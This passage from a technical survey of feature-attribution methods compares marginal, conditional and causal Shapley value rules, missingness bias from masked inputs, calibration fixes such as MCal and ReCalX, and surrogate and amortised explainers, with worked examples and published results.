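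An elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features, did about as well with the marginal rule as the original model did with the conditional rule. Fitting it took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours. When the aim is to learn about the world, changing the model may therefore be easier than changing the removal rule.

In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) consider an applicant or regulator who cannot run a company's model and has only a table of inputs and the model's predictions. Nobody can tell $f$ from $g$ using such a table, so they argue that attributions can only be true to the data. Their network learns from synthetic datasets with known Shapley values, then predicts attributions for new tables. Its accuracy was competitive with methods given two to ten correct explanations. For the copied features, if $f$ and $g$ are equally likely,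 the average of their marginal attributions is (0.25, 0.25), the same as the conditional attribution.

### Objections to both rules

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* calls the choice between the rules a "catch-22". The marginal rule runs the model on inputs unlike its training data, and the conditional rule makes the scores depend on which features someone decides to list.

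Chen and colleagues give an example of the second problem. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit under the conditional rule and the other features' scores fell. They suggest this could help detect a model that relies on stand-ins for an excluded feature such as race, although a simple check of correlations could do so too.

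Listing a redundant feature can even change the score of a feature unrelated to it. Let $A$ and $B$ be independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model return their product. For the input (1, 1), $A$ and $B$ each get a conditional score of 0.375. Now add $C$, an exact copy of $B$ that the model ignores. The score for $A$ rises to 0.417, while $B$ and $C$ get 0.167 each, which together is less than $B$ had alone. If $B$ were a sensitive feature and $C$ a harmless-looking copy, two fairness audits of the same model could report different scores for $B$ just because one of them listed $C$.

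Other objections apply even when the features are independent and the two rules agree. If a model multiplies independent features that average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, although 0.1 is an ordinary value and 10 may be extreme.

The scores can also be a poor guide to action. For the model $f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$, where $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, a person with $x = 1$ gets an attribution of 2. The output is already at its maximum there, so raising $x$ would lower it, though someone might read the positive score as a reason to raise $x$.

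*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some models and inputs, a feature relevant to the prediction gets a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero one. It proposes a different measure of importance as a remedy.

### Adding causes from the real world

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, agree with Janzing and colleagues that keeping a feature means setting it, but they apply the intervention to the world rather than to the program's inputs. The value function is again $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, except that setting one feature can now change others. The attributions for the copied features then depend on why the features match:

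| Cause of the match | $f = x_1$ | $g = x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | (0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0.5) |
| Something else causes both | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |

In the first row, setting $x_1$ to 1 also sets $x_2$ to 1, so the first feature gets credit in $g$ for an indirect effect. Setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$, so the second feature gets no credit in $f$. The marginal rule counts only direct effects and always produces the attributions in the third row. The conditional rule splits the credit in every row, even where neither feature affects the other.

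Heskes and colleagues tested their causal method on a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared a day in October with a day in December, both at about 13 degrees, for which the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal rule gave nearly the same explanation for both predictions, mainly temperature, although 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. The causal method, which treated season as a cause of temperature, credited both features and gave different attributions for the two days.

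An earlier variant, asymmetric Shapley values, averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. It gives the root cause all the credit for an indirect effect, so in the bicycle example it put most of the emphasis on season. It is also fragile, because its scores can change with the declared order even when neither feature affects the other. Suppose two binary features are independent and a model returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. When the output is 1, each feature normally gets 0.25, but declaring that the first feature precedes the second changes the scores to 0 and 0.5.

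Causal attributions require the user to supply at least a partial causal order. For features at the same stage, the user also has to decide whether they influence one another or share a hidden cause. Two people who disagree about the causes will get different attributions for the same model and data. Researchers still propose causal variants, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features needs causal context.

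### Restricting the marginal rule to plausible inputs

A different compromise keeps the intervention but discards implausible results. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, define

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in Z],$$

where $Z$ is the region of plausible inputs. If the intervention affects only the program's inputs, this means building hybrid rows as in the marginal rule, dropping those outside $Z$, and averaging the model's outputs on the rest. In practice, a second classifier trained to recognise altered rows can decide which to drop.

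The restriction guarantees that if two models differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere in $Z$, their values $v(S)$ differ by at most $\delta$ for every $S$, however differently the models behave outside $Z$.

The results depend on how large $Z$ is. In the two-feature data from the first section, the features disagree in 20% of cases, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a probability of 0.1. If $Z$ includes them, the attributions for $f = x_1$ at (1, 1) are (0.5, 0), as under the marginal rule. If a stricter threshold excludes them, the attributions are (0.25, 0.25), which gives the unused feature more credit than the 0.15 it gets under the conditional rule. If the features are exact copies, the only plausible rows are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the restricted rule gives the same attributions as the conditional rule.

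Taufiq and colleagues measured this trade-off with two features correlated at 0.85 and a model that used only the first. The restricted rule gave the unused feature the larger score for 4% of inputs, compared with none for the unrestricted intervention and over 30% for the conditional rule. They then altered the model outside $Z$ so that it also used the second feature there. The share rose to about 10% for the restricted rule and to more than half for the unrestricted intervention.

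They also reproduced an attack on attribution methods using records of 6,172 criminal defendants. The classifier used only race on plausible inputs, and two invented columns correlated with race on all others. The marginal and conditional rules both ranked an invented column first more often than race. The restricted rule ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an invented column first. However, the classifier changed its behaviour at the same boundary that the restricted rule used to drop rows, and a real attacker would be unlikely to choose that boundary.

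### Which attributions can be computed exactly

The rules also differ in how hard they are to compute. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, prove results for several kinds of model. The table applies to linear regression, single decision trees, and ensembles of trees that predict a number:

| Distribution of the features | Baseline Shapley | Marginal | Conditional |
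|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| The rows of a dataset | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Hidden Markov model | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-hard |

Polynomial computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for NP-hard problems, and #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting the solutions to such problems. A hidden Markov model generates the features one after another from a chain of unseen states, and it includes the other two distributions as special cases.

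The second row is the usual situation in practice. Any single conditional value is easy to compute there by averaging the outputs for the matching data rows. Combining the values for all the subsets is difficult, but the marginal rule can do it efficiently by using the model's structure.

That advantage disappears for other models. Exact attributions are hard to compute under all three rules for an ensemble of trees that classifies by majority vote. The same is true of neural networks, for which even Baseline Shapley is hard. These results concern exact values in the worst case, so they do not rule out good approximations. Computing time is therefore a reason to prefer the marginal rule for a regression forest, but a much weaker one for a neural network.

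### Reporting the choice

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions like these. They argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

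Researchers following the checklist state the assumptions behind their scores. Sarpong and Commey trace these assumptions to five choices: the value function, the reference input, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the quantity that a method passes back through a network's layers. Not every method involves all five, but a Shapley value is ambiguous unless its value function is stated. With the copied features, a score of 0.25 for the first feature could come from $f$ or $g$ under the conditional rule, or from either under a suitable causal assumption. Readers also need to know which background rows a study used with the marginal rule, or which estimator it used with the conditional rule.

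## How masked inputs distort a classifier's output

Under any removal rule, the classifier has to process filled-in inputs, many of which are unlike anything in its training data. Its output for such an input changes both because it has lost some evidence and because it responds to whatever replaced that evidence. An attribution method counts the whole change as the effect of the lost evidence.

### Photographs with missing patches

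Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the distortion "missingness bias" in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They divided ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, removed more and more of the patches, and recorded how the predictions of two networks changed. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they blacked out the removed patches. For ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they left the removed patches out of the input, which was possible because transformers work on separate patches.

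When researchers blacked out a random half of the patches, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Scattered black squares make a picture look somewhat like a crossword. The predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least important patches first, which were mostly background. With a quarter of the image removed, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones.

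ViT-S mostly kept its predictions when patches were left out, and when a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. Leaving patches out only partly explains this, because ViT-S also did much better than ResNet-50 when both had blacked-out patches. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with models that answer questions about images, blocking their attention to the removed parts.

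For ResNet-50, masking with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel gave results close to those for black. Blurring reduced the bias, but it also left some of the evidence in place.

In one experiment, the reaction to the mask outweighed the loss of evidence. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, masked patches either at random or starting with the most important. These are ResNet-50's accuracies, averaged over the whole range from no masking to complete masking:

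| Mask | Random patches | Most important patches first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 |

Removing an image's most important patches first should damage a classifier's predictions more than removing random ones. With black and grey masks it did less damage, because important patches tend to lie together, while masking random patches creates a maze-like pattern that itself affects the predictions. Removing the important patches first did more damage, as expected, when the researchers used their own method, layer masking. This method makes each layer of the network process only the visible region. Every mask also gave the expected result when they removed irregular segments instead of square patches.

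### Explanations that depend on the mask's colour

LIME runs the classifier on images like these, with random parts hidden. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations for ResNet-50 with eight mask colours, including black, white and red, and compared the top-ranked patches for every pair of colours. The overlap was barely higher than between random rankings, so switching from a black mask to a red one would give a nearly unrelated explanation of the same prediction.

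The explanations for ViT-S were identical for all eight colours because the method never used a colour, so their consistency is not evidence that they were correct.

Jain and colleagues also removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. For ResNet-50, it made little difference whether the ranking came from LIME on the same network, came from LIME on a different network or was random. The rankings may have been poor, or the black patches may have disrupted the predictions whatever they covered. For ViT-S, removing patches according to its own LIME ranking changed the most predictions.

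Balasubramanian and Feizi compared LIME scores with the location of the labelled object, using a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. With square patches, the similarity was 0.02 for black masks, 0.08 for grey masks and 0.25 for layer masking. The LIME scores for black masks were therefore almost unrelated to the object's location, although a perfect match is not the goal.

### Measuring the shift in predicted classes

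Jain and colleagues tracked the skew through the entropy of the predicted classes, which falls as the predictions concentrate on fewer of them. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the class frequencies on masked and clean inputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of masked inputs that the classifier assigns to class $k$, and $q_k$ is the share of clean inputs. If the clean predictions are spread evenly over $K$ classes, this equals $\ln K$ minus the entropy on masked inputs, so the two measures then agree.

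Suppose a classifier labels half of a set of clean scans "tumour" and half "healthy". With some of each scan masked, it labels 90% "healthy" and 10% "tumour". The missingness bias is

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. The result would be 0 if there were no shift, and $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, if the classifier labelled every masked scan "healthy".

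The measure can miss serious errors. If masking turned half the "tumour" predictions into "healthy" and half the "healthy" ones into "tumour", the frequencies would stay at 50:50 and the score would be 0, although half the predictions had changed.

Missingness bias can also be positive for a classifier that handles missing evidence perfectly. If 60% of the scans are healthy and the mask hides everything, such a classifier always answers "healthy", because that is the best guess, and its missingness bias is $\ln(1/0.6)$, or about 0.51. The score is therefore most informative when the mask leaves plenty of evidence visible.

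### Outlines that act as false evidence

A mask has a shape as well as a colour, so one that exactly follows the edge of a pair of sunglasses hides the sunglasses but leaves their silhouette.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested whether a mask's outline can reveal the object it hides. They masked the labelled object in photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, then repeated the test with each mask cut into quarters and each quarter moved to the opposite corner. This kept the masked area and colour the same but destroyed the outline. The rearranged mask usually leaves part of the object visible, so accuracy should be clearly higher with it. For sunglasses and obelisks, the increase was much smaller with black and grey masks than with layer masking. For some classes, such as T-shirts, accuracy could even be higher with the original mask, which left only the object's silhouette. Colour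 probably contributed, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey.

When the masked object's silhouette is enough to preserve the prediction, the output hardly falls and the object's score is too low. The score can also be too high. When a black mask covered a prairie grouse, the classifier often predicted "black grouse", so the bird's score would include the effect of its new colour.

Training on images with grey patches made the network much more accurate on masked photographs, but the network still relied on the mask's shape for classes such as sunglasses and megaliths.

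Methods that search for the best mask can produce misleading outlines that are not in the photograph. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with rate-distortion explanations, which look for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a prediction when random values replace the rest. For a photograph of a bird, several versions of the search returned a mask shaped like a new bird's head.

This can happen wherever the photograph has an area of uniform colour. If the search keeps a head-shaped group of black pixels from a dark area and fills everything around them with noise, a black head appears against a speckled background. Every kept pixel has its real value, but the outline comes entirely from the contrast with the filler. A random mask would rarely produce such a shape, but the search favours any mask that raises the score for "bird".

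Wäldchen and colleagues point out that filling the masked pixels from the conditional distribution would prevent this. The most likely surroundings for black pixels in a dark area are more black pixels, so the head would disappear. But nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, and the generators used to approximate it can add false evidence too, like the feathers that Agarwal and Nguyen found in the scenery.

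### Limits on how far attributions can move

For the main removal rules, Lin and colleagues prove upper limits on how much an attribution can change when the input or the model changes slightly. They assume that the model's output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs and always lies between $-B$ and $B$.

Under the baseline and marginal rules, a small change to the kept features does not change the filler. Each filled-in input moves no farther than the original did, so $v(S)$ changes by at most $L$ times that distance. Under the conditional rule, the filler's distribution depends on the kept values, so it shifts when they change. If $M$ is the maximum rate at which that distribution can change, this shift can change $v(S)$ by up to a further $2BM$ times the distance.

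The Shapley formula then combines the values of $v$. For $d$ features, these are the largest possible changes in the attributions, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of scores:

| Change | Baseline or marginal rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| The input moves by a distance $\varepsilon$ | $2\sqrt{d}\,L\varepsilon$ | $2\sqrt{d}\,(L + 2BM)\varepsilon$ |
| The model's output changes by at most $\delta$ | $2\sqrt{d}\,\delta$, where $\delta$ covers every possible input | $2\sqrt{d}\,\delta$, where $\delta$ covers only inputs that can occur in the data |

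The same limits hold for occlusion, and those for RISE are half as large.

The conditional rule has the weaker guarantee when the input changes. For normally distributed features, Lin and colleagues give a formula for $M$ that depends on the correlations. For two standardised features, $M$ is 0 if they are independent, about 1.5 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 5 at 0.99. If the model outputs a probability, $B = 1$ and the term $2BM$ is 0, about 3 or about 10 in these three cases. Strongly correlated features therefore allow large changes in the attributions even for a very smooth model.

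The conditional rule uses a model's outputs only on realistic inputs, so two models that behave alike on all real data receive the same explanations. Under the baseline and marginal rules, their explanations can differ because these rules also use outputs on inputs that don't occur in real data.

Lin and colleagues call their limits conservative. With 196 patches, $2\sqrt{d}$ is 28, so a change of 0.01 in the model's output allows the attributions to change by up to 0.28. Their experiments did confirm a practical consequence, that networks trained with a stronger penalty on large weights had more stable attributions.

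However, stable values of $v$ are not necessarily accurate. If a network classified every masked photograph as "crossword puzzle" with the same confidence, the values would be very stable but would contain no information about the photographs.

### Correcting the outputs of a frozen model

Most remedies for missingness bias change the filler, retrain the model or alter its architecture. In March 2026, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* proposed MCal, which requires much less computation. It leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only its logits, the raw class scores that the model converts into probabilities.

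Suppose masking part of a brain scan always lowers the "tumour" logit by 2 relative to the "healthy" logit. If the "tumour" logit was 1.5 higher before masking, it is now 0.5 lower, so the prediction flips to "healthy". If it was already 1.5 lower, it is now 3.5 lower. Adding 2 to the "tumour" logit restores the original difference in both cases.

MCal learns a more general version of this adjustment. If $z'$ is the list of logits for a masked input, the corrected logits are

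$$r = Wz' + b,$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a list of offsets. With $m$ classes there are $m^2 + m$ numbers to learn, which is 20 for the brain scans with their four classes. To learn them, MCal compares masked inputs with their clean originals. If $y$ is the class that the model predicts for the clean input, the loss is the average of

$$-r_y + \ln \sum_k e^{r_k}.$$

This is the usual cross-entropy loss, which is low when the corrected output gives class $y$ a high probability. It doesn't require true labels, because the target is the model's own prediction on the clean input.

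The loss is convex in $W$ and $b$ because it is a convex function of the corrected logits, which are linear in $W$ and $b$. This means that a straight line between any two points on the loss surface never passes below it. Any local minimum is therefore a global one, so training cannot get stuck in a poor solution.

The paper slightly overstates its result when it concludes that training always reaches the same optimal solution. Adding the same number to every offset in $b$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, which means many solutions are equally good. If the masked logits separate the classes perfectly, there is no minimum, because larger and larger weights keep reducing the loss.

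The experiments covered medical images, medical exam questions and tables of patient data. The models were a vision transformer, the language model Llama-3.1-8B and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The original models received black patches, a placeholder word or column averages in place of the missing features. The replacement method used the average colour for images, deleted the words in texts and again used column averages for tables. Retraining meant further training on randomly masked inputs. These are the KL scores, where lower is better:

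| Dataset | Original model | Replacement | Retraining | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue slides | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
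| Breast cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |
| Cardiotocography (table) | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.0034 |

MCal beat replacement on all eight datasets, and it beat retraining on all but the brain scans, where retraining left about a tenth as much bias as MCal. PhysioNet was nearly a tie. On the tabular datasets, the original model and the replacement method both used column averages, yet their scores differ by up to about 40%, so small differences elsewhere may not be meaningful.

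The comparison with retraining was also uneven, because MCal used a separate correction for each masking rate (16 for images, ten for text and tables), while a single retrained model had to handle every rate. When MCal used one correction for all rates, it typically did worse than retraining.

### How superficial the bias is

The paper presents these results as evidence that missingness bias is often "superficial", meaning that it distorts the model's outputs rather than reflecting a flaw in how the model represents the input.

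Low KL scores are weak support for this, because MCal matches the class frequencies largely by construction. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each offset in $b$ is zero, so the average corrected probability of each class equals its frequency among the clean predictions. The KL score is not automatically zero, because it counts predicted classes rather than probabilities, but it is close to what MCal optimises.

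A better test is whether the masked logits still contain the evidence. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, provide a way to state this precisely. Let $V(S)$ be the improvement in the model's average log loss from seeing the features in $S$ instead of none, and let $f_S$ be its output when it sees only those features. They prove that

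$$V(S) = \mathrm{KL}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset) + I(f_S; Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S).$$

The first term is the distance between the true class frequencies $P_Y$ and the output with everything masked. The second is the information that the masked outputs contain about the true class $Y$, and the third is the loss added when the predicted probabilities do not match how often each class is correct. If the bias is superficial, the information is intact and only the other two terms are wrong. Adjusting the outputs cannot increase the information, because it cannot recover evidence that the network has lost by its last layer.

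On the brain scans, MedQA and PhysioNet, the models corrected with MCal were about as accurate as the originals or better at every masking rate, so some of the original errors on masked inputs came from badly placed outputs. Retraining can also change the earlier layers, so comparing the corrected models' accuracy with a retrained model's would help show how much evidence those layers had lost.

MCal can correct only an average distortion, because its adjustment depends on the logits and how much of the input is missing, not on the mask's position or shape. Suppose one mask raises the "healthy" logit by 2 and another of the same size does not affect it. A single offset for both would have to be a compromise, such as −1, which leaves an error of 1 in each case. If a sunglasses-shaped mask produces the same logits as real sunglasses, no correction of this kind can distinguish them.

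The experiments also involved few classes per task, whereas the most dramatic failures in Jain and colleagues' work came from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. MCal would need about a million parameters for that many. According to the paper, MCal may overfit in such cases, and the bias may be harder to correct in some kinds of model.

### Whether the corrected model is still the original

The paper says that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier, which is a problem if the goal is to explain the original classifier. One test for this is Covert and colleagues' condition that a value function must return the model's actual output when all features are present.

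A correction that applies only to masked inputs meets this condition and is part of the removal rule. A single correction for all inputs usually does not meet it, because it also changes the output for the complete input, so the attributions add up to a prediction that the original model did not make.

Separate corrections do not solve this if one of them applies to complete inputs, as in the experiments. That correction learns to predict the model's top class from the model's own logits, and it can always reduce the loss by multiplying the logits by a larger number. The longer it trains, the closer the confidence in every prediction gets to 100%. Anyone who uses MCal for attribution should therefore leave complete inputs uncorrected.

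The paper also tested whether MCal improves LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain-scan model. The test kept only the top-ranked patches and measured how much confidence the model lost. The corrected model lost less, but MCal trains the model's output to match its prediction on the unmasked scan when patches are missing, so this score could improve even if the patch ranking stayed the same.

The ranking of features by Shapley value stays the same if $v$ is the logit of one class and the correction only adds an offset that depends on how many features are missing. The offset depends on every feature in the same way, so if it is $c$ when all $d$ features are missing, each feature's score changes by $-c/d$. A feature that the model ignores now gets some credit, but the order does not change. MCal can reorder the features only through $W$, or because the method measures probabilities instead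 of logits.

Decker and colleagues warn that arbitrary changes to a model's outputs may distort the behaviour being explained. Their correction, ReCalX, divides all the logits by the same positive number, which differs for each range of masking rates. This makes the probabilities more or less extreme but never changes which class ranks first. For example, ReCalX could reduce a 99% probability of "healthy" to 60%, but "healthy" would still be the prediction rather than "tumour".

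A correction that leaves the predicted classes unchanged stays closer to the original model than MCal does, but it cannot reduce missingness bias as measured by the KL score. MCal can undo a wrong prediction caused by the mask, but only by replacing the original model's prediction for that masked input.

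## Models that accept missing features

MCal corrects a classifier's outputs after masking has distorted them. The alternative is to use a model that accepts incomplete inputs. The missing features then need no replacement values, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when it receives only the features in $S$.

Few classifiers accept missing features as they stand, so someone usually has to train a new model or change the existing one. The meaning of $v(S)$ then depends on what the resulting model learned to predict. The attributions may also describe that model rather than the classifier people use.

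### A separate model for every subset

The most direct approach is to train a new model on each subset of the features. The survey by Covert and colleagues includes a 2001 method that does this with linear regressions, and a 2009 version by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. By 2010 their method filled the gaps with uniform random values instead. A variant called LOCO ("leave one covariate out") needs less computation because it trains only one extra model per feature, then compares that model's error with the original model's.

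Ten features require 1,022 extra models, and a photograph with 196 patches would require about $10^{59}$.

The extra models estimate the conditional rule if they are trained to predict the classifier's output with a squared loss, as explained earlier. If they are trained to predict the true label instead, they measure what the features reveal about the label, regardless of how the classifier uses those features.

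Suppose that in the two-feature data the true label always equals the second feature. The deployed classifier is still $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it is right in 80% of cases. For the input (1, 1), the two choices give:

| What the models learn to predict | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's output | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | (0.35, 0.15) |
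| The true label | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | (0.15, 0.35) |

The second row is useful to someone studying the data, but it is misleading as an explanation of the classifier, because most of the credit goes to the feature that the classifier ignores. The mismatch is worse for the input (1, 0), where the classifier outputs 1 but the model trained on labels outputs 0. The scores therefore add up to a prediction that the classifier did not make.

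### Hiding features at random during training

A single network can replace all the separate models. For each training example, the program draws a random subset $S$ of the features, hides the others, and trains the network to predict the label from those in $S$. The network must be able to distinguish a hidden value from a real one, so the designer can use a placeholder that never occurs in the data, or add an extra input for each feature that marks it as hidden or visible.

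With the usual cross-entropy loss, the best output for each partial input is $p(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of the class given the visible features. A real network only approximates this, because it has to use the same weights for every subset of features.

If an organisation deploys this network, the attributions describe the deployed model, because the same weights produce $f(x)$ and every other $v(S)$. If it trains this network only to produce explanations and deploys a different one, the attributions describe a substitute for the deployed model.

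How the program draws $S$ affects the quality of the estimates. If it hides each of 196 patches with probability one half, the number of visible patches is almost always between 70 and 126. The Shapley formula gives every subset size the same total weight, so the network's outputs must also be good when 3 or 190 patches are visible. Drawing the number of visible patches first, with every number equally likely, trains the network on all sizes.

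The draw also has to be independent of the case, and gaps in real records often are not. Doctors tend to order a test when they suspect a disease, so a model trained on hospital records may learn that a missing result is a sign of health. Some programs, such as XGBoost, accept empty cells. But if an attribution method removes a test result by emptying its cell, the output may change partly because the model has learned to associate empty cells with health.

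### A surrogate that imitates the classifier

Often the classifier already exists and has to stay as it is. A surrogate model $g$ can then learn to imitate it from partial inputs:

1. Run the classifier on a complete training input $x$ to get $f(x)$.
2. Draw a random subset $S$ and hide the other features.
3. Adjust the surrogate so that $g(x_S)$ moves closer to $f(x)$.
4. Repeat with other inputs and subsets.

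The surrogate estimates the conditional rule, as do separate models that learn to predict the classifier's output. This holds whether it is trained with a squared loss or with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the classifier's probabilities to the surrogate's.

Frye and colleagues proposed such a surrogate alongside their variational autoencoder, and found the surrogate more stable.

Even with a surrogate, each explanation takes many runs. *FastSHAP*, by Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), trains a further network to output all $d$ scores at once. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, describe it as KernelSHAP's regression carried out over the whole dataset instead of one input. In outline, the network $\phi$ minimises

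$$\mathbb{E}_{x,S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_x(S) - v_x(\emptyset) - \textstyle\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $v_x$ is the value function for the input $x$ and the program draws $S$ with KernelSHAP's weights. For any one input, the Shapley values minimise this expression, so a flexible enough network learns to produce them. After training, an explanation takes one run.

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) combined the two steps for images in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*. They fine-tuned a vision transformer to reproduce the original classifier's predictions from photographs with random patches hidden. They then trained a second transformer to output the Shapley values of the patches.

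Like any other estimator of the conditional rule, a surrogate cannot show which of two duplicate sensors a program reads. Its errors also affect the scores. If $g(x)$ differs from $f(x)$ on complete inputs, the scores add up to the wrong total. Using the classifier itself for the full set easily avoids this. Errors on partial inputs are harder to notice because nobody knows the correct values.

### Masks that give away the answer

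Some methods train a selector network to pick a few features from the complete input and a predictor network to predict the class from those features alone. L2X and INVASE, two well-known methods of this type, train the two networks together.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) warn in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the selector can then encode the class in its choice of mask. With handwritten digits, for example, it could show the first pixel of the top row for every 0, the second for every 1, and so on. The predictor would soon learn the code and name every digit correctly, even though the explanation for each digit would be a single pixel that is nearly always blank.

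The same thing can happen in the two-feature data. Suppose the selector shows the second feature whenever the classifier outputs 1, and shows nothing otherwise. The predictor learns to predict 1 whenever it receives the second feature, whatever its value. For the input (1, 0), it receives only $x_2 = 0$ and predicts 1 with certainty, although $x_2 = 0$ by itself makes an output of 1 only 20% likely. It has learned the probability of the class given both $x_S$ and the selector's choice of $S$, which is not $v(S)$.

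In their method, REAL-X, they train the predictor on random masks, independently of the selector. The selector then has to choose features for a predictor that was never trained on masks that encode the answer. They recommend the same kind of predictor for evaluating other selectors. Covert and colleagues list both L2X and REAL-X as surrogate methods, so a reader can't tell from the category alone whether the masks might encode the answer.

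### Models built from separable parts

Decision trees can handle a missing feature without retraining. When a tree reaches a split on a withheld feature, the program follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, can use this rule to explain the deployed model itself.

However, the result depends on how the tree is built. One tree for the model $f = x_1$ has a single split, on the first feature. When only $x_2 = 1$ is kept, half the training rows go each way, so $v(\{2\}) = 0.5$. Another tree splits on the second feature first and then on the first feature in both branches. The program follows the branch for $x_2 = 1$, where 80% of the rows have $x_1 = 1$, so $v(\{2\}) = 0.8$. The two trees give the same output for every input, but at (1, 1) the first tree's attributions are (0.5, 0), which match the marginal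 rule, and the second tree's are (0.35, 0.15), which match the conditional rule.

Removing a feature is even easier in an additive model, which sums one function per feature, because it only requires dropping that feature's term. Enouen and Liu train such a model with parts of its output masked, so that its terms are conditional Shapley values, available after one run.

They also propose additive models as a check on SHAP. They argue that SHAP values for a dataset are generally trustworthy if an additive model can match a complex model's accuracy on it. Otherwise, the complex model relies on interactions, which SHAP obscures by dividing them among the features. For instance, with a baseline of zero, SHAP gives the product $x_1 x_2$ and the average $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ the same scores, (0.5, 0.5), at the input (1, 1). Additive models with at most pairwise terms often match the best models on tabular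 data, but Enouen and Liu found a large gap on photographs of birds.

Failing the check is a good reason for caution, but passing it proves less than they suggest. By their theorems, SHAP is fully informative only when the conditional values contain no interactions, and correlated features can create interactions even in an additive model. For example, the model $f = x_1$ is additive and passes the check. But in the two-feature data, its conditional values have an interaction of $1 - 1 - 0.8 + 0.5 = -0.3$, and SHAP gives a nonzero score to $x_2$, which the model ignores.

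### Connect Four with hidden colours

Wäldchen and colleagues tried random hiding on Connect Four, where success is easy to measure. Two players take turns dropping pieces into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. The network receives three grids of zeros and ones, which mark the first player's pieces, the second player's pieces and the empty fields. The researchers hid a piece's colour by setting its entry in the first two grids to zero. The third grid still showed that the field was occupied, so the network could always choose a legal move and tell a hidden colour from an empty field.

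Three agents learned by playing against themselves. One always saw every colour. For the others, the program hid a random share of the colours at each turn, up to half for one agent and up to all for the other. Each agent then played 1,000 games with the colours visible against Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by simulating how the game might continue. These are the agents' win rates:

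| Games the opponent could simulate | No colours hidden in training | Up to half hidden | Up to all hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.972 | 0.793 | 0.684 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.66 | 0.469 |
| 2,000 | 0.91 | 0.497 | 0.328 |

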